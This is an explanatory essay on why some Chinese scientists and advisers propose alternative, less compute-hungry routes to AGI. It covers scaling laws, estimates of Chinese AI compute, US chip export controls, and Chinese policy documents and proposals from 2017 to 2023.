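# Alternative routes to AGI as a Chinese answer to the US lead in computing power

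## The compute gap and the case for a different route

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The leading American AI companies are trying to reach it mainly by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. Some Chinese scientists and political advisers want China to pursue AGI through designs that need less computing power. Their basic argument is that the American method favors whoever has the most computing power. The United States has several times as much as China and, since October 2022, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

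Researchers have proposed several designs. Zhu Songchun, the computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), wants systems that learn many open-ended tasks from few examples, an approach Zhu calls "small data, big task". Other researchers copy features of biological brains, such as neurons that communicate by brief pulses. Still others think a general intelligence has to learn through a physical or simulated body.

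The argument combines an engineering claim with a strategic one, and a person can accept either without the other. Knowing what computing power does for an AI model and how much of it each country has helps explain why.

### Training and the scaling law

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of the next word or word fragment (a token). During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. "Compute" is the arithmetic this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly at OpenAI, gives a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. By that rule, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens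 takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine that performs a million billion operations a second would finish in about a day and a half. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text would take the same machine about four and a half months.

What does the extra arithmetic buy? Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the "loss" of each, which is roughly how much the correct next token surprises the model on average. The loss fell along a smooth curve. When the developers matched model size and data sensibly to their budget, it followed

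$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the compute and *C_c* a constant that depends on details such as how the developers split text into tokens. Multiply the compute by ten and the loss shrinks by a factor of 10 to the power of −0.05, or 0.89. So ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 percent. The next 11 percent takes ten times as much again, a hundred times the original budget, and the one after that a thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. This is the arithmetic behind the race for chips: progress is predictable, and each further step costs a multiple of the last.

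The exponent is only a rough guide. In 2022 a DeepMind team fitted a different curve, in work known as Chinchilla after its model. That curve includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall, because some of language is unpredictable. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives its exponent as 0.155 to 0.178, which looks much steeper but applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. On those figures, ten times the compute removes 30 to 34 percent of that part. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any such formula as a local fit to experiments, good over a large but finite range, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected the trend to flatten eventually.

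Both the 2020 finding and its limits matter for the Chinese argument. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made very little difference once its size was fixed. This encouraged the view that scale matters more than clever design. But they mainly varied the shape of one design, the transformer, with a few comparisons to close relatives and an older type of network, so the finding is poor evidence about wholly different designs.

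A flat curve also reduces the disadvantage of having less compute. With the 2020 exponent, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has a loss only about 12 percent higher. The formula predicts loss rather than the ability to do any particular job, so it cannot show whether that difference is trivial or decisive.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of Chinese compute range from 5 percent to about 16 percent of the world total, largely because they count different things. Most use the H100-equivalent as their unit, dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, an advanced Nvidia chip. This unit is crude because it ignores memory bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from ChinaTalk, gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's contemporary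 H200, but its ample memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running finished models. This matters because running models, as opposed to training them, accounts for 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning demand in the cloud, according to *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Tao, Han and colleagues from the consultancy Sinolytics.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese figure, which appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, includes chips that China makes itself.

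China looks weaker when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Google alone owned about 25 percent. But this count leaves out smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which are large sources of compute.

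ChinaTalk tried to include everything that Chinese developers can use, by whatever means, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| How Chinese companies get the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
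| Chips rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That is 14 percent of the world total ChinaTalk uses, 20 million, or 16 percent of the lower total in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 17.1 million. ChinaTalk also made a separate estimate based on what it takes to train and serve China's models, and got nearly the same number for China. The agreement is reassuring, but the ranges in the table show how much guesswork is involved. For instance, the central estimate of smuggled compute in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, almost 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's.

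The most recent figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In October 2026 it projected that Chinese AI companies would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with about 24 percent of their compute rented abroad and 22 percent smuggled, according to a Korean press report (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). The analyst Erich Grunewald also puts the smuggled and rented share at almost half (2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nearly half of Chinese AI companies' compute therefore depends on channels that Washington is trying to close. A new American rule already requires overseas data centers to get a license before renting Chinese firms more than about 750 H100s' worth of capacity.

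Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The tightest limit is currently high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, but Epoch AI projects that the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will matter increasingly by 2028. The gap between single sites is wider than the overall gap. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, so fourteen to one may be a better measure than seven to one for anyone who wants to train one very large model in one place.

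### Three claims and a missing premise

People who argue for a different route often combine three claims. The technical claim is that large models will not reach AGI at any size. The resource claim is that China cannot win a contest decided by compute. The third claim is that China's huge manufacturing base and its variety of practical uses for AI would be greater advantages on another route.

These claims need separate evidence, and the figures above bear only on the resource claim. The figures would be worse for China if scaling up language models were certain to produce AGI, because the country with seven times the compute would probably get there first. Someone can therefore believe that China cannot win on compute and still think the technical claim is false. If it is false, changing route is a gamble, since China would be giving up an approach that works in the hope of finding another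 that reaches AGI sooner and with less compute.

If large models instead stall short of AGI, America's lead in chips matters less than it appears to, and the chip controls hurt China less. But everyone would then need a new design, and American laboratories could pursue one too, using their larger supply of chips.

So even if all three claims are true, the recommendation follows only if the other route also works and rivals cannot quickly copy it.

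To answer the US lead, an alternative route has to work soon enough and on the compute that China can get. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts and with a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, but researchers could still be far from finding the design.

Preventing American companies from copying the method would be at least as hard. AI researchers publish a great deal and change employers often, so a good idea can spread between laboratories within months. If the new method also improves with more compute, as most machine learning methods do, American companies could adopt it and run it on a larger scale, and China would again be competing on compute. A head start might still be worth something, but for a lasting advantage the method would have to depend on something rivals can't get from a paper, such as data from factory floors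 or a large stock of working robots. China's strengths in these areas could support the case for a different route.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese manufacturers generate proprietary industrial data as they put AI to use, and that this advantage depends less and less on cutting-edge chips. Tao and colleagues call applications China's strategic edge and chips its most pressing vulnerability. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers and companies as running several races at once, in efficiency, in adoption and in bringing AI into the physical world, partly because compute and capital are scarce. This evidence supports the view that China has strengths other than chips to compete with, but it gives much less support to the claim that a different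 kind of AI would make better use of those strengths. The commission's data loop starts from open models, which are mostly large language models that anyone can download, and a factory gathers the same data whether it runs one of these or a brain-inspired model.

The resource claim also has critics. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that China does not need parity, only enough chips for a training run on the scale of the leading American ones. CSIS judged that China had enough when that scale was about 100,000 chips, but warns that a single leading model may take millions by 2030 if current trends hold. Recent news suggests that the limited supply of chips is already slowing Chinese developers. In November 2026, the technology company Tencent said that its next model would be late, as EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model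 development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported. It is probably too strong to say that China cannot win, since nobody knows where the race ends, but it is hard to dispute that China starts well behind and is short of the means to catch up.

### Alternative routes and efficient scaling

The advice not to compete on compute can also mean continuing to build large models while wasting less compute. People in the Chinese debate easily confuse this milder approach, efficient scaling, with an alternative route.

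The Chinchilla work shows how a better training recipe can make up for less compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model bigger, with only a modest increase in training text. The DeepMind team found that developers should increase the two about equally, and that the models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares how much compute the two recipes need to reach the same loss. It estimates that the new recipe was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, and four times for one the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Careful choice of data can have a similar effect. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters,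 thanks to pruned and better-selected training data, though it is still a language model with 32 billion parameters. The cheaply trained models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are another example of these efficiency gains.

One way to tell efficient scaling from an alternative route is to ask what the developers would do with ten times as many chips. Developers who practice efficient scaling would train a bigger model and expect its size to make it better. Those on an alternative route might welcome the chips, but a bigger model would not be their main source of new ability. Some projects are harder to classify. A language model made of brain-like pulsing neurons looks like an alternative, but it is a form of efficient scaling if its designers plan to improve it by training it on ever more text.

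Efficient scaling can keep China in the contest for compute, but it leaves the ratio of US to Chinese compute unchanged, because a method that makes compute go four times as far does so for everyone who learns it. Only an alternative route offers China a way out of that contest, and only if the fourth premise holds.

### What "general AI" means in Chinese, and who decides

Chinese policy documents and speeches use the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). "Artificial general intelligence" is one accepted translation, but 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") comes before the whole phrase "artificial intelligence", so the literal meaning is closer to "general-purpose AI". Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined the term's use in hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They concluded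 that the term usually refers to the search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, equal it or exceed it. The form 人工通用智能, which mirrors the word order of the English "AGI", is much rarer.

This matters when someone cites a Chinese leader in favor of AGI. Tao and colleagues write that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, first stressed the importance of AGI at a meeting in April 2023, but that the central government has never formally made AGI a policy goal. These statements are easier to reconcile if the leaders meant versatile AI such as chatbots. "AGI" is the right translation when a speaker goes on to describe a machine with the full range of human abilities, but "general-purpose AI" is safer when the speaker is discussing industry and applications.

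The speaker's standing also matters. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is a national advisory body with more than 2,000 members, who may submit proposals on any subject. The relevant ministries must reply but don't have to act on the proposals, and the CPPCC cannot make law or direct spending. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of China's legislature, can pass and amend laws, though the Party leadership settles major questions before they reach a vote. The committee also invites experts to lecture its members, but these lectures don't commit anyone to act.

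A Politburo study session is likewise a lecture and takes no formal decision. It carries far more weight, because the general secretary speaks at it and officials across the country treat that speech as the policy line. Outsiders can seldom tell whether the invited expert shaped the line or only illustrated it. The title of academician, held by elected members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, does not give them power to decide policy. But academicians sit on the panels that review research plans, and they can send advice upward with a good chance that someone senior will read it. The Party leadership, the State Council (China's cabinet) with its ministries, and provincial and city governments provide the money and issue the binding plans.

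## Alternative routes in Chinese research and planning before the chip controls, 2017 to 2022

Five years before Washington restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Chinese officials backed research on brain-inspired AI and on machines that learn from few examples. The reasons they and Chinese scientists gave at the time are the baseline for judging what the controls changed.

### The 2017 plan

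The main policy document of the period is the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan), which China's State Council issued in 2017. The State Council set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, it wanted China to be the world's main center of AI innovation and expected major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence, autonomous systems, combinations of human and machine intelligence, and "swarm intelligence", in which large numbers of people or machines work on a problem together.

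One purpose of the plan, stated in its opening paragraph, is to build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) for China in AI. Hannas and colleagues take this to mean an ever-widening lead, since a capable AI might produce better versions of itself, but the plan describes no such scenario. The phrase appears only once more, in a passage about original research where the State Council asks for disruptive breakthroughs in theory and methods. The officials seem to have meant reaching new ideas first, after years of following foreign ones.

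The plan barely mentions general AI. The term 通用人工智能 appears once, in a list of research topics, where the State Council calls for data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders the term as "common AI", so its translators presumably did not read it as a reference to AGI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote in 2023 that the plan "names General AI as a key to dominating world AI", but one item in a list isn't enough to support that claim. The nearest thing to a human-level goal in the plan is a call for hybrid systems that learn and think at or above the human level, and those systems may include a person.

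The State Council backed eight branches of basic theory. Brain-inspired computing is one of them, and learning from small samples is an item under another, advanced machine learning. But big-data intelligence comes first on the list, and the State Council counted the country's mass of data among the sources of China's "unique advantage". The later case for small data is in some tension with this emphasis on big data.

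The State Council also admitted that China lagged well behind in high-end chips, and in basic theory and core algorithms. Its remedy was better hardware: graphics processors, neural-network processors, energy-efficient brain-inspired chips and new supercomputers. It did not propose ways to manage with less computing power.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

The following year, Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a more cautious account of AI in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. He said that specialized AI had beaten people at Go and matched professional stenographers at transcribing speech, while general AI was "still in its starting phase" (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). Existing systems could perceive and learn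 but were very weak at abstraction and reasoning.

Tan complained mainly that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took too much human labor. People had to design each network, decide where to use it, and collect and label a large amount of training data. This complaint soon became outdated because a language model needs no labels for most of its training, since the next word in the text is already the right answer. Once labeling was no longer the bottleneck, compute mattered more. Tan also listed energy consumption, reliability and the handling of unfamiliar cases among the problems still to solve, and said that researchers were preparing for theories to follow deep learning. One direction Tan described was to copy how the brain processes information.

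Tan said that choosing "the Chinese path" needed deep thought. He recommended realistic goals, more basic research, better training of researchers and control over key technologies, which had little to do with any one design for AI. A search on topics that included general intelligence, deep learning and brain-like intelligence had turned up 1,325 high-quality American papers and only 248 Chinese ones.

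Four years before the chip controls, the lecture discussed ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that Washington had barred from buying American components earlier in 2018. Tan, a senior scientist, called this a disaster that China should avoid repeating, and urged the country to develop its own low-energy AI chips, software platforms and "foundational" technologies such as brain-like intelligence. Tan treated brain-inspired AI as one more technology that China ought to own, and did not argue that China should prefer it because it might need fewer chips.

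### BIGAI and learning from few examples

Zhu Songchun returned to China in September 2020 to found BIGAI, according to the institute's brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026). He had spent 18 years running a center for computer vision, cognition, learning and robotics at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Hannas and colleagues, BIGAI was the first state AI institute with "general AI" in its name. It worked under the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing, and planned to employ a thousand researchers. It aimed to develop a "grand unified theory" of intelligence and a general agent that could perceive, decide, learn and cooperate on its own, in keeping with human emotions and ethics.

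Zhu's slogan, "small data, big task", reverses what Chinese critics saw as the mainstream approach of using big data for small tasks. An image classifier of that time might train on a million labeled pictures and still do only one job. Zhu's alternative requires the system to start with a good deal of knowledge about how the world works.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot turns the camera image into a description of the objects, what holds them up and what people use them for. A physical model predicts what would happen if the robot moved them. For example, a full glass spills when it tips over, and a plate pushed off the counter breaks. A causal model records which actions cause which changes, such as turning the tap to fill the sink, and this knowledge carries over to other kitchens. A value model ranks the possible results and helps the robot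 infer from people's behavior what they want. The robot can then try out actions in its own simulation and pick a plan, whereas a conventional system would need many demonstrations of the same chore.

A learner with built-in knowledge can learn from few examples because it has fewer explanations to rule out. Each yes-or-no observation can at best halve the list of possible explanations, so a learner that starts with about a million equally likely ones needs about 20 observations to single one out. If built-in knowledge has already cut the list to 16, four observations are enough.

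This approach would clearly save data and might save training compute, but it could easily need more compute in use. Training arithmetic grows in proportion to the data, so a model of the same size that trains on a thousandth of the data needs a thousandth of the arithmetic. But writing the built-in knowledge by hand would take engineers years of skilled work, and training a neural network to learn it, say from video, would use up much of the compute saved. Planning also takes compute every time the system acts. A robot with five possible actions at each of eight steps has 390,625 sequences to choose from, and although a good value model rules most of them out early, doing so takes compute too.

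### Networks that compute only when a neuron fires

For every input, a chip running a conventional neural network multiplies the number arriving at each connection by that connection's weight and adds the result to a running total. A spiking neuron behaves more like a brain cell. It collects signals over time, sends out a pulse only when their total crosses a threshold, and then resets. Since a pulse is either present or absent, the chip doesn't need to multiply. It adds the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's total when a pulse arrives and does nothing otherwise.

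Researchers usually estimate the saving from the energy that arithmetic takes on an older type of chip: 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an addition, and 4.6 for a multiplication and an addition together. A spiking network has to run for several time steps on each input, because the signals need time to build up. Suppose it runs for 4 steps and 15 percent of the neurons fire at each step. Compared with a conventional network that has the same connections, it uses

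$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.15 \times 4}{4.6} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12 percent of the energy. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. At the same firing rate, the advantage is gone by about 34 time steps. The estimate also ignores the energy it takes to move numbers between memory and processor, which often exceeds the energy of the arithmetic itself. And it assumes a chip that can skip silent neurons. Ordinary graphics processors are poor at this, and generally do the same work for a zero as for any other number.

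All of this concerns running a finished network, and training a spiking network is harder than training a conventional one. The standard method calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, but a pulse is all or nothing, so a tiny change usually alters nothing. Researchers therefore replace the threshold with a smooth curve during training, but they then have to trace the error back through every time step, which multiplies the computation. Alternatively, they train a conventional network, which takes the usual amount of compute, and convert it. Neither method reduces the compute needed for training.

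Running models on less electricity would still be useful, because most cloud demand for machine learning comes from running them. But the 12 percent is a saving in electricity, and it relieves a shortage of advanced chips only if Chinese factories can make good spiking chips in large numbers.

Chinese laboratories did have such chips. Hannas and colleagues describe Tianjic, a Tsinghua University chip from 2019 that runs conventional and spiking neural networks, and Darwin Mouse, a Zhejiang University machine from 2020. Darwin Mouse has 792 chips and can emulate about 120 million spiking neurons on 350 to 500 watts. That is modest for a computer of this kind, but per neuron it is more than ten thousand times the power the human brain uses.

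### Learning through a body

An embodied system produces the data it learns from, instead of relying on text people have already written, as a language model does. It senses its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out with a real or simulated body and uses the result to do better next time. Supporters expect this to teach a machine things that people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip an egg.

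Training embodied AI on physical robots is slow. A million attempts at a ten-second task would keep one robot busy for 116 days without a break. Developers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where a thousand virtual robots can make the same million attempts in under three hours. But a computer has to calculate the physics for each of those robots, and often the view from its camera as well. The network that controls the robot may also be large. Embodied AI may therefore save no compute, and its strategic appeal to China lies in the data.

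### What Chinese laboratories were building

Two CSET studies tried to establish how much of this research was going on. For the one published in July 2022, Hannas and colleagues searched Chinese-language sources for organizations working toward broadly capable AI. Based on the organizations' standing, achievements, published research and stated intentions, they listed ten for each of three approaches: mainstream computing, brain-inspired AI, and brain-computer interfaces together with brain-like chips.

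The list gives a fair idea of who was involved but a poor idea of how much effort went into alternative routes. It places BIGAI among the mainstream, compute-intensive organizations and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence under brain-inspired AI, although the latter had built Wudao 2.0, a large model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers also admitted being slow to notice Wuhan, where the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a general AI platform in 2021.

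For the study of "cognitive AI" that followed in 2023, CSET searched in Chinese and English for papers that Chinese scientists had published from 2018 to 2022. The searches covered a dozen areas in which AI fell short of human abilities, such as memory, common sense and learning from few examples. After an expert review and further searches by author and funding code, CSET had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Peking University had the most papers, with 153, followed by the Institute of Automation with 152. BIGAI, which had existed for only two of the five years, had 39.

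CSET concluded that China's work toward general AI was genuine, and 850 papers are enough to show that many scientists were interested in it. The count doesn't measure this work's share of Chinese AI research, because the researchers deliberately left out thousands of papers on routine applications. Some of the 850 are not about alternatives to large models, since generative AI was one of the dozen areas. The researchers acknowledge that they selected papers using expert judgment that outsiders cannot reproduce. They also put 70 percent of the papers at five Beijing institutions, but they calculated this by adding the five totals. A paper with authors at two of the institutions was probably counted twice, so the true share is likely to be lower.

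Most of the money and attention, in China as elsewhere, went to compute-intensive AI, according to Hannas and colleagues. Chinese laboratories had built several very large models, three of them with more parameters than GPT-3, which has 175 billion:

| Model | Developers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M6 | Alibaba | 10 trillion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Pengcheng Lab | 260 billion |
| Pangu α | Huawei, Peking University and Pengcheng Lab | 200 billion |
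| Zidong Taichu | Institute of Automation | 100 billion |

Alibaba's figure is not comparable with the others because only a small part of M6 is active on any one input. Chinese laboratories were already building large models on Chinese systems before the chip controls. Pangu α was developed on a computing system that Pengcheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, had built with Huawei, and Zidong Taichu also relied on Huawei's AI platform.

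Often the same people worked on both kinds of AI. Gao Wen directed Pengcheng Lab while it produced large models, but he doubted that conventional AI would lead to general AI and was moving toward brain-inspired methods. This doubt was common. In a 2020 survey of Chinese AI researchers by members of the same CSET team, 74 percent said that brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, although some respondents specialized in the field and had reason to be hopeful.

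### The reasons they gave

In a draft call for national research projects, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, officials sought neural networks modeled on brain circuits because existing networks needed many labeled examples, coped badly with noise and change, were hard to interpret and used energy inefficiently. Applicants had to build a network of at least a million neurons that matched the performance of existing methods with roughly a tenth of the labeled data or less. Other projects in the call covered spiking networks that could see, hear and make decisions, causal and common-sense reasoning, and household robots that would train in simulated copies of more than a hundred indoor environments.

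The call also included a brain-like chip with at least 200,000 neurons and set a target for its energy efficiency. The officials came closest here to raising a concern about compute, but they did not connect it with foreign suppliers.

Individual scientists gave similar reasons. Xu Wei, who left Baidu to run a general AI laboratory for the chip company Horizon Robotics, complained that existing AI had many shortcomings and wanted machines that learn as efficiently as people. Shi Luping, whose team designed Tianjic, thought the time was right for general AI because engineers could now make artificial neurons that use as little energy as real ones. *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, a later review by Yang, Shen and colleagues, lists the cost of computing first among the weaknesses of deep learning. The 2020 draft call had listed labeled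 data first and energy last.

By 2022, many Chinese scientists already accepted the technical half of the later argument, that the prevailing methods would not lead to general intelligence, and the state was paying some of them to look for others. Officials also knew that China was weak in chips and that Washington could cut off a Chinese company. But none of the 2017 plan, Tan's lecture and the 2020 call contains the argument that China should take another route because it would lose a contest of computing power. Most Chinese laboratories had little reason to make this argument until the fall of 2022, because they could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

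## Chip controls, ChatGPT and the first proposals to the advisory body, 2022 to 2023

On October 7, 2022, the US government announced limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The limits made compute harder to get, which supported the argument for alternative routes to AGI that China could not win a contest decided by compute. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30 weakened another argument for those routes, that large models were a dead end, because the method that needed the most compute now looked like the right one. Over the following year, Chinese officials and political advisers responded mostly to ChatGPT.

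### What the 2022 rule restricted

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required exporters to get a license to ship certain chips to China, which officials would normally refuse. It also restricted chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese factories could not easily make the chips themselves. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, design weapons and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal from the State Council's 2017 plan.

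A chip needed a license only if it reached two thresholds at once. The first was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes a second. The second was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

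The bureau counted artificial neurons and "spiking units" as processors for this purpose, so a brain-inspired chip above both thresholds would have needed a license like any other. Spiking chips of the time were far too weak to need one, but an alternative route that came to depend on powerful imported chips would have faced the same controls.

### The chips Nvidia made to fit

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, was over both lines, and so was the newer H100. Nvidia needed to get under only one of them to keep selling to China. It chose interconnect speed, as CSET notes, and offered the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same processing score as the originals:

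| Chip | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Processing score | License needed under the 2022 rule | License needed after the 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |

Slower links were only a modest handicap in training. They lengthen a run because developers split a large model across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. If H100s spend 80 percent of a run calculating and 20 percent waiting for data from one another, H800s would wait 2.25 times as long, and the run would take 25 percent longer. Engineers can recover some of that time by letting the chips calculate while data is on its way. Even if they recover none, the developer loses a fifth of its effective compute, which by the 2020 scaling law raises the model's loss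 by only about 1 percent.

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that were nearly as good for training as the ones the US had restricted. The first proposals to the advisory body date from this period, when the controls were a serious warning but had not yet caused a severe shortage.

### What Zhu Songchun asked for

In February 2023, Beijing's city government promised to help leading local companies build large models that could match ChatGPT, according to Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023). By the time the CPPCC and the National People's Congress held their annual sessions in March, several members had proposals on the subject.

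Zhu, a CPPCC member, wanted the state to give AGI the same standing as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, first hydrogen bomb in 1967 and first satellite in 1970. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* translates a Chinese press account of the proposal in which Zhu describes AGI as the "atomic bomb" of information technology, with disruptive effects on the military, industry and the governing of society, and as an "ace in the hole" if China develops it first.

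Zhu mainly asked the central government to plan clusters of research, industry and investment funds that would cover every stage of AGI development and stay under domestic control. He said that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unattainable six months earlier, but that ChatGPT had since made it seem achievable to the public. He warned that the gap with the United States might continue to widen. Alongside this warning, the press account listed American spending of more than $3 billion that Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI, another $10 billion to come, and more than $2 billion for AGI research in university laboratories.

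The press account of Zhu's proposal contains nothing about chips or a shortage of compute. Zhu wants China to enter the race with more money and better coordination, and does not suggest avoiding a race it would lose on computing power. The full proposal may have gone further, but the comparison with the bomb also suggests joining the race. Chinese weapons scientists were trying to build, under foreign embargoes, something that other countries already had, so "Two Bombs, One Satellite" is a good precedent for concentrating resources but a weaker one for choosing a different goal or method.

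Zhu's own research still followed an alternative route. CSET's study of BIGAI found that the institute had chosen not to build very large language models. Zhu had also put the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" comparison to high-level state bodies. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that adding parameters to existing models cannot produce AGI. A national program of the kind he wanted might therefore well have funded "small data, big task". But in March 2023, at least as the press reported it, he justified the program by saying that China was falling behind. The press reports do not include the argument for a different course from America's compute-heavy models, which he made in a 2025 interview summarized in CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

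### Rival proposals for large models

Other delegates wanted China to build its own ChatGPT. Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member who founded the cybersecurity company 360, thought China should copy the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. He told the *China Securities Journal* that OpenAI had concentrated on research, while Microsoft supplied engineering and a sense of what makes a good product (Peng (2023), in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*). Zhou proposed pairing large Chinese technology companies with leading research institutes. The companies would turn the research into products, and user feedback would improve the models. He also asked for several national open-source projects, so that outside developers could contribute.

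Zhou counted large models among the technologies where foreigners could hold China by the throat, a common Chinese phrase for dependence on imports. But his remedy was to organize the work better, and he seems to have assumed that the computing power would be available.

Liu Qingfeng led iFlytek, a partly state-owned company known for speech recognition, and sat in the National People's Congress rather than the CPPCC. According to ChinaTalk, he conceded that Chinese models still trailed ChatGPT and asked the state for a national store of training data and a public computing platform where research institutes and start-ups could train models. He wanted the models to run on Chinese processors, storage and operating systems. The US government had put iFlytek on its trade blacklist in 2019, so Liu had more reason than most to worry about foreign suppliers. His company also stood to gain from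 state support for domestic platforms.

Kou Gang, a CPPCC member and university professor, gave the fullest account of the compute problem. He said that foreign companies had a near monopoly on the hardware and software that large models depend on, and that many foreign owners of datasets limited or refused access to Chinese users. He thought China was also wasting the compute it had. Some regions had idle machines while others were short of them, the supercomputing centers ran incompatible systems, and small companies could not afford the fees. He proposed linking the centers by dedicated lines into one national network, with a single login and charges based on use.

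Such a network would help with many separate jobs, since each can go to whichever center has room. It would do much less for a single large training run, for the same reason that Nvidia's slower links were a handicap. An optical channel that carries 400 gigabits a second each way moves 100 gigabytes a second in total, a sixth of the data one A100 can exchange with neighboring chips in that time. Operators can run many channels in parallel, but a training run may involve thousands of chips, and signals between distant cities take several milliseconds each way. Kou's plan could have eased the everyday shortage of computing power, but it would not have given China anything comparable to the largest American clusters.

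The argument that Zhu and others made later combined a concern about compute with an alternative to large models, but in the March 2023 proposals these ideas came from different people. Liu and Kou worried about compute and proposed getting more of it or using it better, because they wanted large models. Zhu had an alternative to large models but did not present it as a way around the shortage, so his 2023 proposal was not the first statement of the later argument.

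### A sentence from the Politburo

The actions of the leadership and the city governments after the March session are better evidence of which ideas had caught on than the proposals are.

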